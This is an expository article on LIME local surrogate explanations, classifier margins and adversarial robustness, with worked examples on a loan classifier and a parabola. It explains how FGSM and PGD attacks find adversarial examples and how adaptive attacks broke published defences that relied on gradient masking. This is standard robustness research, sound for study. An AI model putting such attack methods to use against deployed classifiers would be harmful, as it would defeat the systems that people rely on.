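# Local surrogate explanations, decision boundaries and classifier robustness

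## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model fitted to a complicated classifier's outputs around a single input to show which features drove that prediction. The model is usually linear with a handful of terms, and the best-known method for building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which appeared in 2016. Some researchers have also used surrogates to repair classifiers. If the surrogate shows that a prediction relies on the wrong features, weakening their influence may make the classifier harder to fool. Whether that works depends on the shape of the classifier near the input.

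### The boundary and the margin

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. This divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with a single predicted class, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), a paper on finding the smallest class-changing perturbations, defines the boundary as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. With only two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, g(x). The classifier picks one class where g(x) is positive and the other where it is negative, and the boundary is the set where g(x) = 0.

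The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines robustness at a point as this distance, and notes that it does not depend on the true label. The margin can therefore be measured on unlabelled data, but a wrong prediction can have a large margin. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) addresses this by making the margin negative wherever the classifier is wrong.

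For a linear score, g(x) = w·x + b, the margin has an exact formula. Suppose a lender's classifier uses three features in comparable units: income, debt and years in the current job. It approves an application when the score g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2 is positive. An applicant at x = (2, 1, 1) has a score of 4 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 3 and gets the loan.

Adding a change δ to the input adds w·δ to the score, so reaching the boundary takes a δ with w·δ = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The change must therefore have a Euclidean length of at least |g(x)|/‖w‖₂. A change parallel to w can reach the boundary with exactly this length, so this is the distance from x to the boundary. For the applicant, ‖w‖₂ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the margin is 3/3 = 1.

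Robustness tests on images usually measure change differently, letting every feature move by up to ε. Such a change can reduce the score by at most ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + ε|w₃|, which happens when each feature moves the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. Setting this equal to |g(x)| gives ε = |g(x)|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the same formula. For the applicant, ε is 3/5 = 0.6. Lowering income and job years by 0.6 each and raising debt by 0.6 brings the score to exactly zero, and moving them any further in those directions flips the decision.

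Both results are special cases of a rule that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives for a family of distance measures. The margin is |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size one.

| How the size of a change is measured | Margin | For the applicant | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | \|g(x)\| / ‖w‖₂ | 3/3 = 1 | (1.33, 1.33, 0.33) |
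| Largest change in any one feature | \|g(x)\| / ‖w‖₁ | 3/5 = 0.6 | (1.4, 1.6, 0.4) |
| Sum of the changes in all features | \|g(x)\| / largest \|wᵢ\| | 3/2 = 1.5 | (0.5, 1, 1), among others |

The choice of distance measure matters most when there are many features. If a linear classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₂ is 1 but ‖w‖₁ is 100. An input with a score of 1 is a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, yet shifting every feature by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score is enough to reach it. The size of that shift depends on ‖w‖₁, and a summary listing ten weights would cover only a thousandth of that sum. This is a reason to doubt that a short explanation can describe fragility well.

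Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that many small changes add up, and demonstrated this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary test images wrong, but 99% when every pixel could move by a quarter of its range in the worst direction. High accuracy on ordinary images does not by itself protect a classifier from such changes. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), when the averages of two classes lie close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate must also have low robustness.

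### Attacks as measuring instruments

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, require that the altered input be close to the original under a chosen distance measure and that the classifier mislabel it. The perturbation budget, ε, sets the maximum distance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 per colour value, or 8 steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. The budget is a crude proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel makes a large numerical change that people cannot see.

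Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Geometrically, an input is safe at budget ε if the classifier labels it correctly and its margin exceeds ε. For a linear classifier one can simply check. For a large neural network the exact margin is generally out of reach, so researchers search for adversarial examples and count how often the search fails. (Certification methods can prove a lower bound on the margin for some networks.)

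A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack does not rule one out, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs the least computation of these methods. It computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear classifier this is the 0.6 calculation above, and no other change within the budget raises the loss more. On a neural network, FGSM only estimates the most damaging change, using the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and returning to the permitted range whenever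 a step leaves it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a network on CIFAR-10 that was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Current evaluations combine several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standardised set of four attacks. It also reports a stricter figure, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly both unaltered and under each of these attacks except AutoAttack.

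A robust accuracy figure means little unless both the attack and the perturbation budget are given. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one type of PGD-trained network has an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave so linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on piecewise-linear networks. It found that inputs and their FGSM counterparts lie on different linear pieces, and that there is more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random ones. This counts against the strict version of the linear explanation, though many short pieces can still add up to a nearly straight line. Mądry and colleagues observed that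 at small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. A linear surrogate is probably a fair guide very close to an input, but it may be a poor one further out, in the directions that matter most for robustness.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

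min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

With a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form. The worst perturbation lowers the true class's score by ε‖w‖₁, so training pushes that score past the decision threshold by at least that much for each example. With a network, an attack has to approximate the maximum, and training against a weak attack produces a less robust network. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε, networks they trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of examples that the one-step method produces.

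Training on PGD examples worked when the network was large enough. Mądry and colleagues argue that size matters because a boundary that must stay outside a box around every training point is more complicated than one that only separates the points. Training also takes more computation. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, an attack of T steps makes each training batch take T + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

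The method has improved considerably since 2017 but has not closed the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the public RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. On unaltered images it reaches 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that deficit comes from differences in architecture. Across the 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 8/255 category, the average shortfall is 12.01 points against the best ordinary model and 7.59 against ordinary models of the same or a related design.

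### When robustness is only apparent

FGSM and PGD both need an informative gradient to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises when the gradient becomes uninformative but the adversarial examples remain. This can easily happen with the lender's classifier. If it returns only 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and hides the score, its output is flat on both sides of the boundary. The gradient there is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. A test with FGSM would show an improvement, even though the boundary has not moved and the applicant at (2, 1, 1) is still 0.6 away from a refusal.

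Published defences have made the same mistake in less obvious ways. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. They also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

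- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that adapting the original attack to the defence is often enough to uncover the adversarial examples that masking hides. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested with one, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen that they selected from recent conferences. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated,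 which makes it hard to measure robustness with a single trustworthy number.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a defence that combines a network's internal predictions over several noisy resolutions of an image. The defence appealed partly because its gradients looked meaningful to people. Pushing an image towards "cat", for example, produced cat-like features. On CIFAR-10 it scored 61.8% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this score to masking by the defence's randomness and by its rule for combining predictions, and an attack that accounted for both brought robust accuracy down to about 11%. The sample was only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be explained by sample size. Robust networks often have interpretable gradients, but a network can have interpretable gradients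 without being robust, so a readable explanation is not evidence of a wide margin.

Attacks can also be faulty. An earlier version of the same re-test had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which exaggerated the defence's weakness. More often, though, errors in testing make a defence look stronger than it is. If a defence has passed only FGSM, or a PGD test that ignores how the defence works, the result shows only that those particular searches failed, which can happen even if the decision boundary has not moved.

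### Three properties that share a name

Writers use "robust" in at least three senses. Everything above concerns robustness to worst-case changes, where an adversary picks the most damaging change within a set limit.

Robustness to natural shifts means coping with data that differ from the training set for ordinary reasons, such as blur, different lighting or an unfamiliar background. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car, and so may fail when the background changes. Nobody chooses the new background to defeat the classifier, and the change may be far larger than any perturbation budget allows.

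Improving one of these may not improve the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as their attack, but the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, about the same as a network with no special training (89.4%). Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Random noise mostly cancels out along any given direction, whereas the small changes in an attack add up along one. In the car example, an explanation that exposed the highway cue could help with new backgrounds without changing the worst-case margin.

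The third property is the stability of the explanation. An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone recomputes it or alters the input slightly. A linear classifier with 10,000 small weights has the same weights at every input, so its explanation is perfectly stable, but the classifier can still be very easy to fool. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs can give different weights for the same classifier. Using "stability" for explanations and "robustness" for classifiers avoids much confusion.

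A local surrogate describes the decision boundary near one input. Making a classifier harder to fool means moving the boundary so that more inputs are on the correct side and farther from it than the perturbation budget. A simple, accurate model of the nearby boundary might help with this, or it might be accurate only about details that don't matter for robustness.

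## Fitting a sparse linear model around one input

LIME can query a classifier without access to its internals. It makes altered copies of one input, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. The software they released differs from the paper in several ways, some of which matter a great deal when studying a decision boundary.

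### The objective

Let f be the classifier's output for one class, usually a probability, and let x be the input. LIME looks for the surrogate g that solves

minimise over g in G: L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

G is the family of permitted surrogates, such as linear models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

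L = sum over the altered copies z of π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z′ is a simplified description of the copy z, D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. The kernel width determines which copies count as near the input, since a copy's weight is 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at distance 2σ.

The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar points out that in practice LIME optimises only the loss, and that the user has to choose K.

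The objective does not use true labels. The surrogate imitates the classifier, including its mistakes, so a close fit is no evidence that a prediction is correct. Samples are also easy to get because they don't need true labels. Gruber notes in *LIME and Sampling* that the classifier can supply an output for any point in the feature space, so the only limit is computing time.

### Interpretable representations

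An explanation that lists thousands of pixel values is hard to understand, so LIME describes each altered copy with a vector of zeros and ones, z′, which can differ from the classifier's own features. For text, each entry shows whether a word is still present. For images, each entry shows whether LIME keeps (1) or greys out (0) a superpixel, a patch of adjoining pixels with similar colours. LIME then turns the vector back into a text or an image and passes that to the classifier.

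Molnar gives the example of a decision tree that detects spam comments on YouTube. The tree assigns a spam probability of 0.99 to "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Of five variants with some words removed, the two that keep "channel!" score 0.99 and the three without it score 0.17. A linear formula with one variable, 0.17 + 0.82c, where c is 1 if "channel!" is present and 0 otherwise, fits all five scores exactly.

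For another comment, "PSY is a good guy", no removal changes the prediction, so LIME gives every word a weight of zero. The comment may still be close to the boundary, because LIME only removed words, and adding "channel!" might well change the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a representation can be too weak to explain a classifier's behaviour. For example, keeping and removing patches will not reveal why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A more general difficulty for robustness is that a superpixel's weight estimates the effect of deleting that region, and the classifier may respond quite differently to a slight change in the same pixels. An attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget moves each colour value by at most 8/255, whereas greying out a patch can move values by half their range.

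For tables, the released code divides each numerical column into four bins by default, each holding a quarter of the training values. An entry of z′ is 1 if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the input's. If the loan applicant's income is in the top quarter, the explanation gives a weight to "income in the top quarter" rather than to income itself, so the surrogate treats all incomes in that bin the same.

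### Sampling in the paper and in the released code

For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly choose how many parts of the input to keep, then which ones. The resulting copies range from almost intact to almost empty, and the kernel is supposed to make the fit local by giving the emptier ones little weight. The paper's illustration shows samples scattered around the input, with the nearby ones drawn larger.

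For tabular data, the LIME package's documentation says that the code instead draws numerical values from a normal distribution centred, by default, on the mean of the training data. Users can choose to centre it on the input.

That description applies when binning is off. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, describes the default procedure, with binning on. For each column, LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin. (The R version of LIME draws uniformly within the bin, according to Gruber.) *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that these samples do not depend on the input. The input affects the explanation only through the bins it falls into.

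The weights do not make up for this. In the source file, *lime tabular*, the squared distance between a sample and the input is the number of columns in which their bins differ. The kernel is exp(−distance²/(2 · width²)), with a default width of 0.75√d for a table with d columns. A sample that differs from the input in every column has a weight of exp(−d/1.125d), or 0.41, however many columns there are. A typical sample, which differs in three quarters of the columns, has a weight of 0.51. An exact match has a weight of 1, so the surrogate is only weakly local with these settings.

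Molnar calls sampling from the centre of the data problematic, but he also credits it with making it more likely that some samples receive a different prediction from the input. Without such samples, LIME has little to learn from. One alternative, which *LIME and Neighborhood* attributes to Laugel and colleagues, is to draw the samples locally instead of relying on weights. Some methods go further and sample around the nearest part of the decision boundary.

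The code also draws each column independently, which destroys any correlation between them. For a lender's data, it might generate a 20-year-old who has spent thirty years in the same job. The classifier scores this person, and the surrogate is fitted partly to that score. Gruber thinks this could distort explanations in principle, but did not observe it in his own experiments.

### Choosing K features and fitting the weights

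Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every combination of K features, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation they call K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. A heavy enough penalty sets every weight to zero. Features enter the model as the penalty decreases, and LIME stops when K have entered. Because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, LIME then refits the model on those K features by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

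The released package uses different rules by default. If K is 6 or less, it starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the fit most. If K is larger, it fits all the features at once and keeps the K with the largest absolute product of weight and input value. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds this penalty negligible at the default of 5,000 samples.

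Along with the weights, the package returns the intercept, the surrogate's output for the input, and R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. As a quick check, a user can compare the surrogate's output with the classifier's.

Random sampling can change the line LIME fits. Gruber ran LIME twice on a sine-shaped function, changing only the random seed, and got completely different lines. Using more samples made the difference negligible but required more computation.

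### Reading a boundary off the surrogate

With two classes, the surrogate's decision boundary is the set of points where its output is 0.5 if it was fitted to probabilities, or 0 if it was fitted to the score g(x) from the previous section. For a linear surrogate w·x + b, this boundary is a straight line with two features, or a flat surface with more. The margin formula then gives an implied margin of |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ for scores, or |w·x + b − 0.5|/‖w‖₂ for probabilities.

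The calculation requires numerical features and the intercept b, which the usual bar chart of weights leaves out. If the surrogate's inputs are words or superpixels, the 0.5 line only separates combinations of kept and removed parts, so the distance to it does not measure a change in pixel values.

The decision boundary is harder to locate when there are several classes, because LIME explains each class separately. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier labels a photograph "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. The relevant boundary here is where the surrogates for the two guitar classes give equal outputs, not where the probability of "electric guitar" is 0.5.

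The boundary LIME estimates also depends on whether it fits probabilities or scores. A classifier may convert its score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so that a score of zero becomes 0.5. The classifier's own boundary is the same on either scale, but a straight line fitted to the probabilities will generally cross 0.5 at a different point from where a line fitted to the scores crosses zero. In classification mode the LIME package accepts only probabilities, so fitting scores means treating the problem as a regression.

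### A worked example with a parabola

A classifier with two features and the score h = x₂ − x₁² has the parabola x₂ = x₁² as its boundary. The input (1, 0.8) has a score of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it lies just below the curve.

The true margin is the shortest distance from (1, 0.8) to a point (t, t²) on the parabola. Setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives 2t³ − 0.6t − 1 = 0, so t ≈ 0.919. The nearest boundary point is about (0.919, 0.844), and the margin is √(0.081² + 0.044²), or about 0.09.

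Now suppose the training data are independent standard normal values, binning is off, and LIME fits h itself with unlimited samples and no ridge penalty. The kernel is exp(−d²/2ν²), where d is now the distance from the input. With two columns, the package's default width is ν = 0.75√2, so ν² = 1.125. A narrower kernel with ν = 0.25 is included for comparison.

Multiplying the density of the samples by the kernel shows where the fit takes place. The product is another normal distribution, centred at the input divided by 1 + ν², with variance s² = ν²/(1 + ν²) in each direction. For the default kernel, the centre is (0.47, 0.38) and s² is 0.53. The score at that centre is about +0.16, so the default surrogate describes a neighbourhood centred on the opposite side of the boundary from the input.

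The x₂ part of h is already linear, so only x₁² needs approximating. Let m be the x₁ coordinate of the centre, and write x₁ = m + u. Then x₁² = m² + 2mu + u². The u² term has no upward or downward trend across a symmetrical neighbourhood, so the best line replaces it with its average, s². Substituting u = x₁ − m gives the surrogate

x₂ − 2m·x₁ + m² − s².

| | Default kernel (ν² = 1.125) | Narrow kernel (ν = 0.25) |
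|---|---|---|
| Centre of the weighted samples | (0.47, 0.38) | (0.94, 0.75) |
| Variance s² | 0.53 | 0.059 |
| Surrogate | x₂ − 0.94x₁ − 0.31 | x₂ − 1.88x₁ + 0.83 |
| Output at the input (true value −0.2) | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| R² | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Implied margin (true value 0.09) | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Feature kept if K = 1 | x₂ | x₁ |

The default surrogate overstates the margin by a factor of about three and a half. The narrow surrogate's estimate is much better but still about 30% too large, despite an R² of 0.97. R² averages the error over the whole neighbourhood, but the boundary is so close to the input that even a small error there can change the margin by a large percentage.

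Centring the samples on the input would not fix the default surrogate. With the centre at (1, 0.8), the surrogate would be x₂ − 2x₁ + 0.47. Its weights would match the slope of h at the input exactly, but its constant would still be too low by s², and the implied margin would still be 0.33.

The default surrogate is more useful for finding the direction to the boundary than the distance. The direction it gives is to raise x₂ and lower x₁ by nearly equal amounts. Moving the input that way reaches the real boundary after a distance of about 0.10, hardly farther than the shortest route. A surrogate can therefore identify a change that alters the classification while greatly overstating how large it has to be.

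Molnar shows a starker case with a single feature, where the estimated effect at one point can be negative, positive or absent depending on the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing LIME's samples more efficiently, recommends a small width where the classifier's output is highly non-linear. It adds that a sensible width is difficult, if not impossible, to set when the shape of that output is unclear, which is the usual reason for running LIME. A narrow kernel also leaves few samples with enough weight to influence the fit. OptiLIME, a variant covered in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), automatically picks a width that balances fidelity against stability.

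With binning on, both feature values of the input in the same example fall in the top bin, because the top quarter of a standard normal distribution starts at 0.67. The fitted surrogate is −1.14 − 1.14z₁ + 1.69z₂, where each z is 1 if that feature is in its top bin. Its output is −0.59 wherever both features are in their top bins. The point (0.7, 3) therefore gets the same explanation as the input, although its true score is +2.51. According to the surrogate, the predicted class changes only when x₁ drops out of its top bin, 0.33 away from the input. Narrowing the kernel would make no difference, because h is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, and the kernel gives the same weight to all points in the same bin.

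### What a short explanation hides

Ribeiro and colleagues limit K because nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of weights, even if each one is easy to understand. A short list can still show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and the list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. They also tested whether people can use such lists to repair a classifier.

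"Why Should I Trust You?" reports a test of whether LIME lists the right features. The test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten features for any prediction, so the correct features were known. When asked for ten features, LIME recovered more than 90% of those the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME can find a short list when one exists, but weaker evidence of how well it explains a large neural network that combines weak evidence from thousands of pixels.

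Explanations that list few features may also be more stable, though the evidence is thin. In Gruber's experiments, the variation in weights between runs was constant when LIME selected few features and erratic when it selected many. He did not think this was enough to support a rule of thumb.

If LIME may keep only one feature in the parabola example, the kernel width determines which one it keeps. Under the default kernel, x₂ has a slightly larger weight than x₁ (1 against 0.94). Both features vary equally in the weighted samples, so x₂ improves the fit more and LIME keeps it. Refitting gives x₂ − 0.75, where the constant stands in for the average of x₁². This surrogate equals +0.05 at the input, so it predicts the wrong class. With the narrow kernel, LIME keeps x₁, and the surrogate −1.88x₁ + 1.58 predicts the right class and implies a margin of 0.16.

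The choice of feature also depends on the selection rule. When K is above 6, the package multiplies each weight by the input's value for that feature. With the default kernel, this rule would compare 0.94 × 1 with 1 × 0.8 and keep x₁. A reader who sees only the top feature would then get a different answer, even though the classifier, input and samples are the same.

Leaving out features also makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The lender's score from the previous section was 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2, where x₂ is debt, and the decision for the applicant at (2, 1, 1) stayed the same under changes of up to 0.6 in every feature. If a surrogate drops debt and adds this applicant's debt term, −1, to the constant, it becomes 2x₁ + 2x₃ − 3. The score is still 3, but the margin rises to 3/4 = 0.75. The margin is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it rises whenever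 the surrogate drops terms without changing the score at the input.

The error is modest with three features, but for the earlier classifier with 10,000 small weights, a ten-feature surrogate would overstate the margin a thousandfold. Checking the ten weights would not reveal this error, because they could all be exactly right.

### Trees, rules and splines

The objective does not require a linear surrogate, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit of several surrogate families and choosing among them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains that the surrogate must be simple enough to read but have enough capacity to follow the classifier's local boundary.

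Decision trees split the space with a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019), in *FAT Forensics*, treat sampling, weighting and fitting as interchangeable parts. In their tree example, they use a sampling method that guarantees examples of both classes near the input, fit a tree to the classifier's predictions, and present the path from the root to the input's leaf as the explanation. A tree can represent a bend in the boundary that no single line can, but its boundary is a staircase that would need many steps to follow even a short piece of the parabola closely.

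A rule explains a prediction by giving conditions under which the prediction holds. *Which LIME should I trust?* describes a method that rates its rules, called anchors, by coverage, which is how often the conditions apply, and precision, which is how often the prediction stays the same when they do. For the parabola, "x₁ is above 0.93 and x₂ is below 0.86" guarantees a negative score, since 0.93² is about 0.865. The nearest edge of this rule is 0.06 from the input, so the true margin must be at least 0.06. A rule that never fails cannot overstate the margin, as the linear surrogates above did. In practice, the method estimates precision from samples, which can miss rare exceptions.

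Splines are curves made from short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. A surrogate built from them could follow the parabola closely, and one with a squared term would reproduce h exactly at any kernel width. But the explanation would then contain a curve for each feature instead of a weight. Raising x₁ lowers the score at x₁ = 1 and raises it at x₁ = −1, so no single weight describes its effect everywhere.

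## What mathematical analysis says about surrogate accuracy

LIME's weights depend on random samples, but with enough samples they settle on values that can be calculated. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg calculated these values in two papers, *Explaining the Explainer* and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Their formulas show that LIME picks out the right features for simple classifiers. They also show that LIME's weights usually differ from the slopes of the classifier's score, which are needed to calculate a margin.

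### What the weights converge to

The main theorem in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers the released code for tables with binning on. It assumes that the classifier's output f is bounded, that the input lies within the range of the training data, and that the fit uses neither a ridge penalty nor feature selection. As the number of samples grows, the weight of column j approaches a limit that simplifies to

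β_j = (average of f over samples in the input's bin for column j) − (average of f over samples in the other bins).

Both averages use the kernel weights. A LIME weight therefore compares one bin with all the others.

If the score is linear, with coefficient a_j for column j, the other columns cancel and β_j is a_j times the difference between the average value of x_j inside the bin and outside it. In this case, β_j does not depend on the kernel width. Features that the classifier does not use get a weight of zero, even if the classifier is non-linear.

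The multiplier depends on where the input lies. For a feature with a standard normal distribution, it is about 1.69 if the input is in the top quarter and 0.43 if it is in the quarter below. So two features with the same influence on the score can get weights that differ by a factor of about four. The weights still identify the features that matter, but they don't give the direction to the decision boundary.

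The limit is also additive, so the weights for a sum of two scores are the sums of the weights for each score. Garreau and von Luxburg use this to bound how much a small change to the classifier can alter its explanation. With ten columns and default settings, if two classifiers' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, their weight vectors are at most about 0.14 apart.

The theorem is much less useful for deciding how many samples to draw. For ten columns, an output between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, its formula gives a worst-case figure of more than 10²⁰ samples. LIME draws 5,000 by default, and in the paper's simulations that was enough for the weights to cluster around the predicted values.

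*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a closed form for LIME's weights on text and finds that they are meaningful for linear classifiers and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that if the classifier is smooth, a region's weight is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. A pixel's integrated gradient is the average slope with respect to that pixel along the straight path from a baseline image to the input, multiplied by the change in the pixel. The weight therefore reflects the whole path from a deleted region to an intact one, and pixels with opposite effects can cancel out. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that LIME can produce misleading artefacts when it explains tree-based models.

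### How a kernel width can erase a feature

*Explaining the Explainer* analyses a slightly different version of LIME, in which a sample's weight depends on its Euclidean distance from the input. The theorem assumes a linear score, normally distributed samples with the same variance in every column, bins at the quantiles of that distribution, and no ridge penalty. Each surrogate coefficient is again proportional to the corresponding partial derivative of the score, but the constant of proportionality now depends on the kernel width and can be zero.

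As in the parabola example, the kernel shifts the centre of the weighted samples to a point between the data's mean and the input. If that point falls exactly in the middle of the input's bin, the average of x_j is the same inside the bin as outside it. The difference is zero, and so is the weight. This happens when

ν² = σ² · (ξ − m) / (m − μ),

where ν is the kernel width, ξ is the input's value, m is the midpoint of its bin, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the data.

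Suppose the feature follows a standard normal distribution, the score rises by 1 for each unit of the feature, and the input's value is 0.5. The input then falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67, whose midpoint is 0.34, so the critical width is about 0.70.

| Kernel width | LIME's weight for the feature |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +0.43 |
| 1 | +0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.19 |

Below the critical width, the weight has the wrong sign even with a linear classifier and unlimited samples. A critical width exists whenever the value lies in the half of either middle bin that is farther from the mean. For a normal distribution, that covers about 24% of values.

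Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the score 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no influence. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ became zero while that of x₁ did not.

They also calculated the surrogate's output at the input itself, and it is generally wrong. For a linear score, the surrogate returns the score at the weighted average of the samples in the input's cell. In the example above, with a width of 1, that average is 0.33 instead of 0.5. The error depends on the bins, so drawing more samples does not remove it.

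With the bin-counting distance in the released code, changing the kernel width cannot remove a feature from the explanation of a linear score in this way, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports that it can for other scores.

### Very narrow kernels

A differentiable function looks more like a straight line as one zooms in, so a narrower kernel should give a more accurate surrogate. *OptiLIME* (2020) makes this argument using Taylor's theorem, and finds in a toy example that fidelity falls and stability rises as the kernel widens. But narrowing LIME's kernel only reduces the samples' weights, without moving them closer to the input.

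With binning on, the closest sample that isn't identical to the input differs from it in one column. At a kernel width of 0.1, that sample's weight is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². 5,000 such samples have a combined weight of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is negligible compared with the ridge penalty, so every feature's coefficient is practically zero.

The same thing happens without binning. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data. At a kernel width of 0.1, LIME returned only zeros, because nearly all the kernel weight was on the input itself. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features.

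*GLIME* (2023) describes the problem as instability. When the sample weights approach zero, the regression has too little effective data to determine all the coefficients, and repeated runs give different results. LIME was more stable with the kernel switched off than with kernel widths of 0.25 or 0.5. The two accounts are compatible, since if every weight is close to zero, the ranking probably depends on which few samples happened to land nearest the input.

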